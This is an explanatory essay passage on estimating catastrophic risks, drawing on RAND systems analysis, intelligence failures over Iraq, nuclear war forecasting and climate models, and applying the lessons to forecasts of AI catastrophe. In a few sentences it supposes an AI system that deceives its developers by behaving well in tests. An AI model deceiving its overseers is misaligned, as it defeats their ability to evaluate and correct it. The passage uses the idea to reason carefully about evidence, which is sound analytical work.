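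A better test would be to choose scientists and social scientists at random, pay them to study the arguments on both sides for several months, and compare their estimates before and after. If their estimates moved most of the way towards those of the field's members, the members are probably worried because of what they have learned. If the estimates hardly moved, selection is the more likely explanation.

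## Systems analysis at RAND and all-source intelligence

Governments paid people to answer composite questions long before existential risk studies existed. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed systems analysis to help the United States Air Force choose its weapons and plans. All-source analysts in intelligence agencies combine secret and public information to judge what other countries have and what they will do. Both professions have had decades to learn what goes wrong when someone combines many specialists' answers.

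### From depth charges to a science of warfare

Systems analysis grew out of operational research, in which scientists from many fields advised commanders during the Second World War. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* gives an example from 1941, when British aircraft were damaging very few German submarines. Crews set their depth charges to explode at 100 feet because a submarine usually had time to dive that far before an attack. The physicist Patrick Blackett and his colleagues noticed that pilots nearly always missed submarines at that depth because they could no longer locate them. The submarines that pilots could still locate were only about 25 feet deep. After crews changed the setting to 25 feet, they did so much better that captured Germans thought the British had a new explosive.

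This answer needed physics, statistics and knowledge of how submarine captains behaved. But the objective was obvious, and the next attacks showed whether the scientists were right.

RAND started in 1946 as part of an aircraft company and became independent in 1948. Its researchers hoped to treat the whole of warfare scientifically, as Hounshell (1997) describes in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*. In 1947 the mathematician Olaf Helmer suggested that military problems also needed economists and political scientists. RAND hired some, but many of its engineers thought social science was soft. The physicists worked behind an electronic security door and were on poor terms with much of the staff.

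A systems analyst sets an objective and lists ways to achieve it. She then models what each would cost and accomplish, accounting for how the enemy would respond, and changes her assumptions to see whether the best option stays the best. In RAND's *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter warns that the calculations matter less than asking a fruitful question, inventing good alternatives and interpreting the results well.

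### Paxson's bombers and Wohlstetter's bases

Edwin Paxson led RAND's first large systems analysis, which his team finished soon after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. The team made calculations for more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs to find how the Air Force could do the most damage to the Soviet Union for the least money in a single strike. The answer was a huge fleet of cheap bombers, much like those of the Second World War. Air Force officers, nearly all of them pilots who wanted more advanced planes, hated it.

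Their dislike doesn't show that the answer was wrong, but the study had two worse problems, which calculating another 400,000 combinations wouldn't have fixed. It ignored how little nuclear material the United States had. When bombs are scarce, losing even a cheap bomber matters, because its bomb is lost too. The study also considered only a single strike, and the best plan for one strike may be a poor plan if the war continues.

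RAND's researchers called this the specification problem. They didn't know exactly what to maximise, or whether they could maximise anything given how uncertain a nuclear war would be. A second broad study, of air defence, also failed to solve it. Hounshell says RAND then gave up on a general theory of air warfare and turned to narrower problems, with much more success.

One of these was where to keep the bombers. According to RAND, Wohlstetter's study began in 1951 with questions from the Air Staff. The Air Force had planned to keep most of its bombers in the United States in peacetime and to move them to about 70 overseas bases when war broke out. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) compared this plan with several alternatives. They looked at each base's distance from its targets, the best places to enter enemy airspace, its supplies,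 and the places from which the enemy could attack it.

Improving one of these distances can worsen another. A base near the Soviet Union shortens the flight but is also easier for Soviet bombers to reach. A plane that could fly from America without refuelling would be enormous, costly and easier to intercept. Refuelling in the air avoids this but requires many tankers. A host country might also restrict the use of its bases, so Wohlstetter and colleagues suggested spreading them among many countries.

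The table uses invented numbers to show how such a comparison works. Each option costs the same in total.

| Option | Bombers the money buys | Survivors of a strong Soviet attack | Survivors of a weak one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight from overseas bases | 1,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Fight from America, refuel in the air | 400 | 360 | 380 |
| Fight from America, refuel on the ground overseas | 800 | 600 | 760 |

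An aircraft designer who looked only at cost would choose the first option, and a security officer who looked only at the share of bombers lost would choose the second. The third is best against a strong attack and second best against a weak one. Wohlstetter and colleagues recommended it because bombers would spend little time on the vulnerable overseas bases. They called the original plan a gamble that Soviet capabilities were low and would stay low.

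Hounshell suggests that no other RAND systems study had as much influence on Air Force policy before 1962. Wohlstetter and colleagues note that the Air Force was already moving towards their preferred system, which made their advice easier to take than Paxson's. The study's influence isn't evidence that its estimates of how many bombers would survive were accurate, and no Soviet attack ever tested them. Wohlstetter and colleagues also assumed a war had started when they compared the bases, so the study's success doesn't show that RAND could estimate how likely a war was.

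The objective was also unsettled. In 1952 the RAND strategist Bernard Brodie studied the hydrogen bomb with a physicist, an economist and a missile engineer. The engineer left after three weeks because he couldn't bear the work. Brodie concluded that bombing the Soviet Union would be national suicide because of the retaliation it would provoke. If he was right, the number of bombers that could reach their targets was a poor measure of success, although bombers that could survive an attack might still have deterred one.

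### Expert judgment and its critics

Much of what RAND's analysts needed to know didn't follow from any established theory. In *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences* (1959), Helmer and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher defended using expert judgment in such cases. They started from the difference between explaining and predicting. In an exact science, explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. An astronomer, for example, uses the same laws to explain the last eclipse and to predict the next one.

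In the inexact sciences, which for Helmer and Rescher include medicine, engineering and most of social science, experts can predict some things they cannot explain. A doctor may correctly sense that a patient will get worse without being able to say why. Helmer and Rescher conclude that these fields need their own methods of prediction, including the systematic use of experts and simulations in which people play the opposing sides. Helmer later helped develop the Delphi method, in which experts revise their forecasts over several rounds. Aligica and Herritt (2009), in *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, add that he considered local and tacit knowledge crucial.

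This is a good reason not to dismiss a forecast of AI catastrophe merely because it isn't derived from a theory. It helps much less in choosing between forecasters, because if people can predict well without being able to explain why, a bad forecaster can also claim knowledge that is hard to put into words.

In the 1960s systems analysis spread through the Pentagon and into civilian government, and it drew criticism. *Cost/Effectiveness*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1963, cites the Berlin Airlift, in which American and allied planes carried more than a million and a half tons of coal into the blockaded city. Planes are not normally a sensible way to carry coal, and the airlift was worth its cost only because of its political effect. An analyst whose objective was to deliver coal cheaply would have left that effect out.

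Johnson, in *A Litany of Horrors*, says that RAND's conclusions about counterinsurgency during the Vietnam War were badly wrong. He blames a preference for formal, deductive work over research on real societies. RAND did employ people who studied the Soviet economy and how Soviet leaders made decisions, but that knowledge would have been of little use for understanding a Vietnamese village.

The sociologist Ida Hoos made a similar complaint about social policy in her 1972 book *Systems Analysis in Public Policy*. She objected to the idea that methods from defence and aerospace would work equally well on problems such as crime and welfare, where people disagree about the objective and much of what matters is hard to count. For example, an office that tries to minimise the cost of each welfare case can lower that cost by making it hard for people with complicated problems to apply.

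Estimates of AI catastrophe are open to the same criticism. The number of chips a company owns is much easier to model than whether its managers would listen to a warning, so a detailed model of the chips can make the whole estimate look better founded than it is.

### How intelligence analysts combine evidence

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had biological weapons, was making chemical weapons again and had restarted its nuclear programme. The WMD Commission (2005), which investigated the failure for the president, called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about these weapons. Its chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, describes in detail how the analysts worked.

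An all-source analyst uses several kinds of evidence, each of which reveals only part of what a government is doing.

| Evidence | What it can show | What went wrong with Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepted communications | What a government is trying to buy | Most of the goods also had innocent uses |
| Satellite images | Buildings, vehicles and movements | Analysts mistook ordinary activity at ammunition depots for the movement of chemical weapons |
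| Human sources | Plans and intentions | One man, code-named Curveball, supplied nearly all the information on mobile biological-weapons plants, and he made it up |
| Open material | Politics, society and the economy | The agencies had no effective system for using it |

Analysts also have to know how their colleagues collected the evidence. Satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites in Iraq more than doubled from 2001 through 2002. The analysts didn't realise how much coverage had increased, so they interpreted the new pictures as a sign of new activity, when much of the apparent rise may have come from taking more pictures. Reports of AI systems misbehaving could also rise because more people are testing the systems.

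A National Intelligence Estimate is the agencies' joint answer to a question. After someone senior requests one, the National Intelligence Council defines what it will cover, and one of the council's officers oversees a draft. The agencies comment on the draft and send representatives to argue over the wording. An agency that still disagrees can add a dissent. Outside readers then review the draft, and a board chaired by the director of the CIA gives final approval. This usually takes several months. A senator requested the Iraq estimate with a three-week deadline, so the agencies held one long meeting. The commission doubted that more time would have changed the main conclusions.

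The procedure can hide disagreement about the parts of a question. Most agencies agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The CIA wouldn't have reached this conclusion without Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which it thought were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which knew more about centrifuges, thought the tubes were for something else, but considered Iraq's other activities sufficient evidence.

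An integrator who trusted the Department of Energy about the tubes and the CIA about everything else would have had no basis for the conclusion, but a reader could not tell this from the phrase "most agencies believe". Similarly, two of Carlsmith's reviewers agreed on a total of 2% but disagreed about the premises, and anyone who saw only their totals would have thought they confirmed each other.

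### Layering

The commission used the term "layering" for building one judgment on another without carrying forward the uncertainty of the first. A Senate committee had already found the same effect in 2004, in conclusions that the Acronym Institute reproduces. One senior analyst told the commission that the chemical-weapons specialists had been coming to think Iraq didn't have much of a programme, until Curveball's reports about biological weapons appeared. The specialists then reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other too, and became more confident that Iraq had chemical weapons.

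That inference is reasonable if analysts carry the uncertainty forward. Suppose they are 70% sure that Iraq has biological weapons. They think chemical weapons are 80% likely if it does and 30% likely if it doesn't. The probability of chemical weapons is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 65%. If Iraq has chemical weapons, they think there is a 75% chance that the trucks in the satellite pictures are carrying them, so the overall probability is 0.65 × 0.75, or about 49%. Analysts who treat each earlier judgment as a fact will report 80% for chemical weapons and 75% for the trucks.

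In layering, people assume that the earlier steps are true and then forget that this was an assumption. The multiple-stage fallacy includes the opposite mistake, forgetting to assume the earlier steps when estimating the later ones. Layering could also happen in AI forecasts. A political scientist might estimate a 40% chance of disempowerment if alignment is hard, and a later writer might quote the 40% without the condition.

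Layering also makes errors harder to correct. By early 2004, travel records had shown that Curveball wasn't in Iraq when he claimed to have been at a biological-weapons plant. This should also have lowered confidence in the chemical judgment, but readers couldn't have known that because the estimate didn't say that the chemical judgment depended on the biological one.

The estimate contained warnings, but they were easy to miss. The agencies twice stated that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme before admitting, on page 13, that they knew less about it than they had before the 1991 Gulf War. The public version left out much of the cautious language and many of the dissents, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

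Analysts had also treated the question of Iraq's weapons as mostly technical, though it was partly political. A review published by the CIA says that their judgments rested almost entirely on technical analysis. They didn't seriously consider that Saddam Hussein might have destroyed his weapons to get sanctions lifted while staying vague about it to look strong. The commission doubted that consulting experts on Iraqi politics would have helped, because those experts shared the assumption that he would never give the weapons up.

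### The accuracy of Canadian forecasts

The Iraq estimate is famous because it was wrong, so it is weak evidence of how accurate intelligence analysts usually are. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, measured accuracy using reports that 15 Canadian government analysts wrote about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In the internal versions, the analysts gave numerical probabilities for most of their forecasts, such as a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months.

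Experts from outside the analysts' division then judged what had happened. After removing forecasts with no number or an unclear outcome, Mandel and Barnes had 1,514 left, and 94% of them were on the right side of 50%. The average Brier score was 0.074. This score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), so zero is perfect and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The analysts were underconfident. For example, events they called 75% likely tended to happen more often than that. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't.

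The Canadians' forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political forecasters in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. But the two groups answered different questions, and the Canadians may have had easier ones. Managers also reviewed the Canadians' forecasts, often after consulting other experts, so the organisation deserves part of the credit for their accuracy.

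About 20% of the numerical forecasts had unclear outcomes, usually because they were worded too vaguely. Leaving these out didn't explain the result, since the Brier score rose only to 0.090 when Mandel and Barnes included them with partial scores.

In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) repeated the exercise with forecasts that used words such as "likely", which they translated into numbers. They report that the 2,013 forecasts they could score were again very accurate and somewhat underconfident. They found no support for the idea that the forecasts were accurate mainly because the topics were easy. For example, the most important judgments in the reports were as accurate as the rest.

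American evidence is less clear. One study found that a prediction market, in which intelligence staff bet on events, was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. But the reports rarely gave numbers, so the researchers had to ask other analysts what probabilities the reports implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* points out that those analysts' own forecasts were as accurate as the market. Their readings of the reports also closely matched their own opinions, so the study may not have measured the reports' accuracy at all.

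### Borrowing these methods for AI catastrophe

Some of this practice would improve estimates of AI catastrophe even though nobody can score them. Analysts could state which judgments depend on which others, and list the original source of each important figure. The commission complained that intelligence analysts often couldn't tell whether several reports came from different people or from one person. Similarly, ten papers that take their timelines from one survey provide only one piece of evidence about timelines.

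Numbers also help prevent misunderstandings. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military planners put the chance of success at about 30% but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". He took this as encouragement. A minister who reads that AI poses a "real risk" of extinction could take that to mean 1% or 50%.

Analysts should also say when they are describing the worst case. Some analysts leaned towards worst-case assumptions because American troops might soon face Iraq's weapons, but this wasn't stated in the estimate. A safety researcher may have good reason to plan for an AI system that deceives its developers, but an estimate of the probability of catastrophe should also account for the cases in which the system doesn't deceive them.

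Analysts need to be especially careful when they suspect deception. Iraq said the aluminium tubes were for rockets, and they matched those in rockets it had already declared to inspectors. Some analysts dismissed the explanation as a cover story. Similarly, people who fear deceptive AI may discount a system's good behaviour in tests.

Good behaviour may be weak evidence, but it suggests deception only if deceptive systems are more likely to behave well than honest ones. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system is deceptive, and that deceptive systems pass a test 90% of the time and honest ones 99%. A pass should then lower the probability of deception to about 18.5%, and an analyst who raises it makes the same mistake as the analysts who studied Iraq.

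Reviewers can look for errors like this. The commission wanted groups assigned to argue against the prevailing view, but warned that they shouldn't only take a harder line. A review of an AI risk estimate would likewise need some people looking for reasons the figure is too high and others looking for reasons it is too low.

However, the Canadian record gives little reason to trust an intelligence analyst's probability of AI catastrophe. The analysts made hundreds of forecasts, which covered about a year at most. In *Probabilistic Forecasts and Reproducing Scoring Systems*, a RAND study of how to reward honest forecasts, Brown (1970) notes that it may take many forecasts to tell accurate forecasters from inaccurate ones. If a single event doesn't happen, that is only weak evidence for a forecaster who gave it 1% over one who gave it 10%. If they give those same probabilities for 100 independent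 events and none of them happen, the odds favour the first forecaster by nearly 14,000 to 1.

Mandel and Barnes also scored only unconditional forecasts. About 15% of the judgments in the Canadian reports were conditional, like most of Carlsmith's premises, and the analysts didn't put numbers on the conditional judgments. Researchers could start recording conditional forecasts about AI and score the ones whose conditions come true. They might learn fairly soon who is good at predicting whether companies will release a system after a worrying test, but they couldn't begin to learn who is good at predicting whether people can recover from a trillion-dollar disaster until one happened.

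## Who could judge the probability of nuclear war

Nuclear war is the closest earlier case to AI catastrophe, because people during the Cold War had to judge the probability of a catastrophe that had never happened and that no single profession understood. The United States had dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities in 1945, but no country had used them against an enemy that could retaliate with its own. Whether that would happen depended on radar and bomb design, how armed forces behave under pressure, and what a few leaders would decide in a crisis.

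### Generals and Whiz Kids

When Robert McNamara became US Secretary of Defense in 1961, he brought in young civilian analysts, nicknamed the Whiz Kids. An officer complained to Time that they "have never fired a shot in anger." According to *The Logic of Nuclear Exchange and the Refinement of American Deterrence Strategy*, a 29-year-old Whiz Kid ended one argument by saying, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." The essay doesn't name him, but people usually attribute the line to Alain Enthoven, an economist from RAND. Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, had a similar answer for officers, quoted in The American Conservative: "How many thermonuclear wars have you fought recently?"

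The retort works against anyone who claims experience of nuclear war, but it doesn't make the analyst an expert either. It also leaves out what officers did know, such as how quickly crews could get bombers off the ground and how often orders went astray.

But their job was to prepare for war, not to estimate how likely it was. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes one person as saying, "Only people without responsibility can ignore unlikely possibilities." Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, was so pessimistic about its strikes that it assigned four hydrogen bombs to a Russian city the size of Hiroshima. Like some of the analysts who later studied Iraq's weapons, it was planning for the worst case.

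Weapons physicists had the firmest knowledge, because they learned at once from tests when they were wrong. They expected the 1954 Castle Bravo test in the Pacific to yield five or six megatons, and it yielded 15. But their knowledge covered the smallest part of the question, since they couldn't tell from the size of an explosion whether a leader would order one.

The civilian strategists had mostly trained in science, mathematics or economics, and the Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* describes their ideas as based largely on deductive reasoning. Deduction worked well when they could check their assumptions. Wohlstetter, for example, could work out how exposed a bomber base was. Enthoven told WGBH that American strategy in the 1950s was built on the assumption that the Soviets were overwhelmingly superior on land. Analysts could test that assumption by comparing the two sides' forces. This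 mattered because a side that expects to lose a conventional war has more reason to use nuclear weapons.

Deduction worked less well for predicting how a nuclear war would unfold. William Kaufmann, also of RAND, wanted to strike only military targets at first, to give the Soviets a reason to spare American cities. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, he recalls telling General Power that an all-out attack meant "signing your death warrant." He also admits that nobody could guarantee the Soviets would show the same restraint. Critics pointed out that Soviet leaders couldn't tell what incoming missiles were aimed at.

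The economist Thomas Schelling used games to try to make up for the lack of experience with nuclear war. Between 1961 and 1963 he helped run three-day crisis exercises at Camp David, with players as senior as Attorney General Robert Kennedy (Arms Control Wonk, 2017). The games could show how American officials behaved under pressure, but not how Soviet officials would, because Americans also played the Soviets.

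Diplomats and Soviet specialists claimed to know how the real Soviets would behave, and their record in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was mixed. That September, American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union probably wouldn't put nuclear missiles in Cuba, when the missiles were already arriving. In October, Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev personally, correctly advised President Kennedy that Khrushchev would accept a deal that let him say he had saved Cuba. *Politically unthinkable* argues that scenarios of nuclear use still neglect this kind of knowledge, and that they rarely discuss past crises or explain why a leader would come to find using the weapons attractive.

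### Accidents

Nuclear weapons might also go off without any leader deciding to use them. In 1958 Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, studied this risk with the psychiatrist Gerald Aronson and the statistician Albert Madansky. They considered both mechanical accidents and people who might set off a weapon without permission.

In his part of the study, Madansky explained why the risk could be above zero even though no weapon had ever exploded by accident, a record some people found reassuring. Suppose each flight carrying a bomb has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. The Air Force would still have a 37% chance of completing 10,000 flights without one. If it then made 100,000 more flights, it should expect about ten explosions.

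Iklé's team recommended safeguards such as coded locks, which the United States later fitted to many of its weapons. People who disagreed about the probability of an accident could still see that a lock would reduce it.

Organisation theorists studied the same problem decades later. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are so complicated, and their parts so closely linked, that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used military records to test this idea on nuclear weapons. During the Cuban crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook what was probably a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, which sent pilots running to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An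 officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

The fighters never took off, which is some evidence that the safeguards worked, but the last safeguard was a man in a car, which isn't very dependable. Sagan's evidence is very good on how organisations fail, but it doesn't give a yearly probability of war.

### Kennedy's odds and Snow's certainty

Kennedy later told his aide Theodore Sorensen that the odds of war during the Cuban crisis had seemed to be between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, attended the same meetings and later thought the risk of nuclear escalation might have been as high as 1 in 100. Neither man calculated his figure. They weren't describing exactly the same event, but this difference hardly explains such a large gap.

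Kennedy's one advantage over every specialist was that he knew best what he was willing to do. But he didn't know that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against an American invasion.

C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist, warned in 1960 that unless countries restricted nuclear weapons, some of the bombs would go off within ten years. Schelling recalled in his Nobel lecture that Snow had called thermonuclear war a "mathematical certainty" and that nobody seemed to find this extravagant.

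Snow argued that if every bomb has some chance of going off, a world with enough bombs will almost certainly see an explosion. The logic is sound, but he didn't know the chance for each bomb. The world's stockpile reached about 70,000 weapons in 1986. If each had had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploding that year, there would have been about seven explosions. There were none, so the true chance was probably much lower.

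### From a crisis to a war

Martin Hellman, an engineer best known for his work in cryptography, wanted something better than impressions. In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), he borrowed a method that engineers use for nuclear reactors. They start with events that could begin an accident and estimate the chance of each further failure. Hellman applied it to one route to war, a crisis like the Cuban one:

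| Step | Hellman's figure | Result so far, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start such a crisis | 3 times in 50 years | 6% |
| It grows into a crisis like Cuba | 1 in 3 | 2% |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | 0.2% to 1% |
| This leads to full-scale nuclear war | 10% to 50% | 0.02% to 0.5% |

The yearly risk from this route is therefore between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200, or about 2% to 33% over 80 years.

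The first two rows are based on history, but the historical data are sparse. The chance of exactly one Cuba-like crisis in 50 years is 37% if the true rate is 2% a year, 19% if it is 0.5%, and 15% if it is 6%, so the record is weak evidence for any of these rates over the others. The last two rows are judgments about what leaders would do, and they account for all of the 25-fold range.

The total also leaves out other routes. Hellman called on scientific bodies to estimate how often deterrence would fail. Congress ordered a study that Johns Hopkins APL traces to his proposal. That study, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), lists seven classes of scenario that could lead to nuclear war: preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic (where a third party sets off a war between two others), accidental, unauthorised and misinformed. These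 can overlap, so adding up separate estimates could count some wars twice. In *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War*, Seth Baum and colleagues (2018) describe 14 scenarios and collect 60 historical incidents that might have led to war, as a first step towards calculating a total.

The National Academies committee didn't calculate an overall probability of nuclear war. It concluded that there is little direct evidence to base one on and that the relevance of such a figure to policy is unclear. It saw more value in smaller questions, such as the chance that a detector at a border crossing will pick up radioactive material. That is reasonable for someone choosing detectors, but a government deciding how much to spend on preventing nuclear war, compared with preventing pandemics, still needs at least a rough idea of the overall probability.

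### Eighty years without a nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This refutes Snow's certainty, but it is much less helpful for deciding among the lower estimates other people gave. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would be 0.99^80, or about 45%. At 0.1% a year the chance would be about 92%, and at 5% it would be about 2%.

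Someone who initially considered those three figures equally likely should now assign a probability of about 66% to the lowest, 32% to the middle one and 1% to the highest. The long peace is therefore strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5% but weak evidence against 1%. A yearly risk of 1% would still mean a 55% chance of nuclear war in the next 80 years.

The peaceful end of the Cuban crisis is even weaker evidence. It had at least a 50% chance if Kennedy's estimate was right and about a 99% chance if Bundy's was, so it favours Bundy's estimate by a factor of two at most.

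These calculations assume a constant risk, which is clearly wrong, because October 1962 was far more dangerous than most months. Survival may also be weaker evidence of low risk than it looks, because if a war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to notice that the low estimates were wrong. But most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors, so this only partly excuses people who gave high estimates.

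### Specialists and superforecasters

The largest survey of specialists on nuclear risk is by Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. Their report, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, also lists earlier surveys. The table gives some of the median answers.

| Year asked | Event | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
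| 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 30% (non-specialists) |
| 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | not asked |
| 2022 | Nuclear weapons reduce the world's population by at least 10% by 2100 | 8% | 4% (superforecasters) |
| 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 | 5% | 1% (superforecasters), 10% (the public) |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises the tournament that produced the 2022 figures. In percentage points, specialists and superforecasters were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. In the 2024 survey, the 110 specialists' median forecast was five times that of the 41 superforecasters. The specialists also disagreed with each other, with the middle half of their answers running from 1% to 18.5%. Their forecasts didn't differ noticeably by years of experience.

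History provides little evidence about which group is right. Spread evenly over 21 years, the specialists' 5% is a yearly risk of about 0.24%, and the superforecasters' 1% is about 0.05%. At those rates, the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for the 80 years since 1945 would have been 82% and 96% respectively. Someone who trusted both groups equally before considering this record should now favour the superforecasters by only about 54% to 46%.

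New events might not settle the question either. Williams and colleagues asked participants how their estimates would change if a nuclear weapon exploded by accident before 2030. About half the specialists would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, but roughly 15% of participants would lower theirs, because the shock might lead governments to take more care. The sample included very few people from eastern Europe or East Asia, so the survey largely lacked specialists with direct experience of Russia, China and the Koreas.

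The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes an attempt to find the sources of such disagreements. In three workshops, 36 people, including nuclear specialists, country specialists and forecasters, considered imaginary crises in which 25 people had died. They estimated the chance of each step towards a nuclear attack on a US state. If the crisis crossed every threshold in turn, there were five steps: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert, nuclear use in the region, US nuclear use, and the attack itself.

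If a scenario has five steps, a 10% chance at each step gives the whole scenario a probability of 1 in 100,000, while a 1% chance at each gives 1 in 10 billion. A tenfold disagreement about each step therefore becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the whole. In one scenario involving China, the participants' answers differed by a factor of about 10²⁰. Some of the tiniest figures were probably just a way of saying "never", and some participants struggled with conditional probabilities.

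Participants' field of expertise was unrelated to how likely they thought escalation was. On average, they gave a 70% to 75% chance that the attack, if it came, would follow the route they each considered most likely. But they disagreed about which route that was, naming between five and eight in each scenario, so many of them must have been overconfident.

Governments use such estimates anyway. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence judged in autumn 2022 that if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson, there was a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons. The Russians withdrew that November before Ukraine could surround them, so nobody knows whether 50% was reasonable.

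### Which parts had experts

Nobody could rightly be called an expert on the overall probability of nuclear war, though several groups had expertise on parts of the question, mostly where they could find out that they were wrong. Physicists could explode a bomb, officers could time a drill, and Enthoven's office could count Soviet divisions. Iklé and Sagan could study accidents that stopped short of an explosion. Thompson also deserves some credit for his advice about Khrushchev, but he knew Khrushchev personally, and that knowledge would have been much less useful with a different leader in Moscow.

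The hardest part to judge is what leaders would do after someone used a nuclear weapon against a country that could retaliate with its own. Hellman's estimate and the Carnegie workshops both depend on that judgment, but such an attack has never happened. Schelling, who studied the problem for decades, called the absence of nuclear war a "stunning achievement" in his Nobel lecture, then allowed that it might have been "stunning good fortune" instead.

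## Integrated assessment models of climate change

Economists use integrated assessment models to estimate how much harm one more ton of carbon dioxide does. The answer depends on atmospheric physics, ecology, economics and ethics, and the models combine all four in one set of equations. The result is a single figure, the social cost of carbon, which the US government has used to judge whether regulations are worth their cost. Nobody could calculate the probability of nuclear war from start to finish in this way, partly because no equation describes what a leader will do in a crisis.

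### The links in DICE

The economist William Nordhaus developed the best-known of these models, DICE, around 1990. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes a recent version. In the model, people and machines produce goods, which causes emissions. The emissions build up in the atmosphere and warm the planet, and the warming reduces output. People then have less to consume and invest, which affects later emissions, so the model contains a feedback loop, unlike Carlsmith's premises.

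| Link | How DICE handles it | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and capital to output | A standard growth formula with UN population forecasts | Economists, demographers |
| Output to emissions | Emissions per dollar of output, minus what policy prevents | Energy economists, engineers |
| Emissions to carbon in the air | The land and oceans absorb a smaller share as they fill up | Carbon-cycle scientists |
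| Carbon in the air to temperature | Doubling carbon dioxide eventually causes 3 °C of warming | Climate physicists |
| Temperature to lost output | The damage function | Economists, ecologists, doctors, crop scientists |
| Future losses to a cost today | A discount rate that starts at 4.5% a year and declines | Economists, moral philosophers |

The damage function is the hardest of these to get right. With the coefficient from Barrage and Nordhaus's 2023 working paper, it is:

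Share of output lost = 0.003467 × (warming in °C)²

At 3 °C above the preindustrial temperature, the loss is 0.003467 × 9, or about 3.1% of world output. Of this, 1.6 percentage points come from published studies of climate damage and 1 point comes from a study of tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate changes abruptly or irreversibly. The authors added the last half point to allow for what the studies omit, which they say generally includes lost species, extreme weather and social unrest. They also warn that the equation isn't suitable for warming above 4 °C.

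Discounting then converts future losses into a present cost. At 5% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as 76 cents today, and at 1% it counts as $37. The modellers calculate the social cost of carbon as the amount by which one extra ton of emissions would reduce the discounted value of all future consumption. For a ton emitted in 2020, Barrage and Nordhaus get $32 with a 5% discount rate and $485 with a 1% rate. Tripling the damages has a much smaller effect, raising their estimate under the economically optimal policy from $50 to $124.

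Political scientists don't appear in the table because DICE has no equation for whether governments will act. In the optimal-policy scenario, every country charges the same carbon price from 2025, an assumption Barrage and Nordhaus call highly optimistic.

### Who is answerable for the joins

Specialists can check the individual parts of a model, but the modellers decide what information passes between them. The climate equations in DICE pass only the average global temperature to the damage function. An ecologist might think that a forest could adapt to 3 °C of warming over three centuries but not over one. DICE calculates the same percentage loss of economic output at 3 °C in both cases, because its damage function does not include the speed of warming.

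Mistakes made when one field relies on another's findings can last for years. Nordhaus cited a 2008 survey of tipping points, led by the climate scientist Timothy Lenton, to justify a smooth damage function. He wrote that the survey had found no critical tipping points with a time horizon under 300 years until warming reached at least 3 °C. Keen, Lenton and colleagues argue in *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) that this misrepresents the survey. The 300 years was how long the Greenland ice sheet would take to melt after it tipped, and according to the survey, the tipping could begin this century.

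The timescale still matters to economists because slow melting postpones much of the damage. But Nordhaus's readers would have thought the climate scientists endorsed his equation. To notice the problem, an economist checking DICE would have had to read the climate survey closely, and a climate scientist would have had to read an economics manual. The 2023 version of DICE includes some damage from tipping points.

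Keen and colleagues also object that DICE can't produce an economic collapse, however large the damages are. The problem was especially clear in the original version, where the damage term, *d*, entered output as 1/(1 + *d*), so even a *d* of 100% reduced output by only half. The form of this equation, rather than any evidence, ruled out the possibility that warming could destroy the economy.

### The 1994 survey

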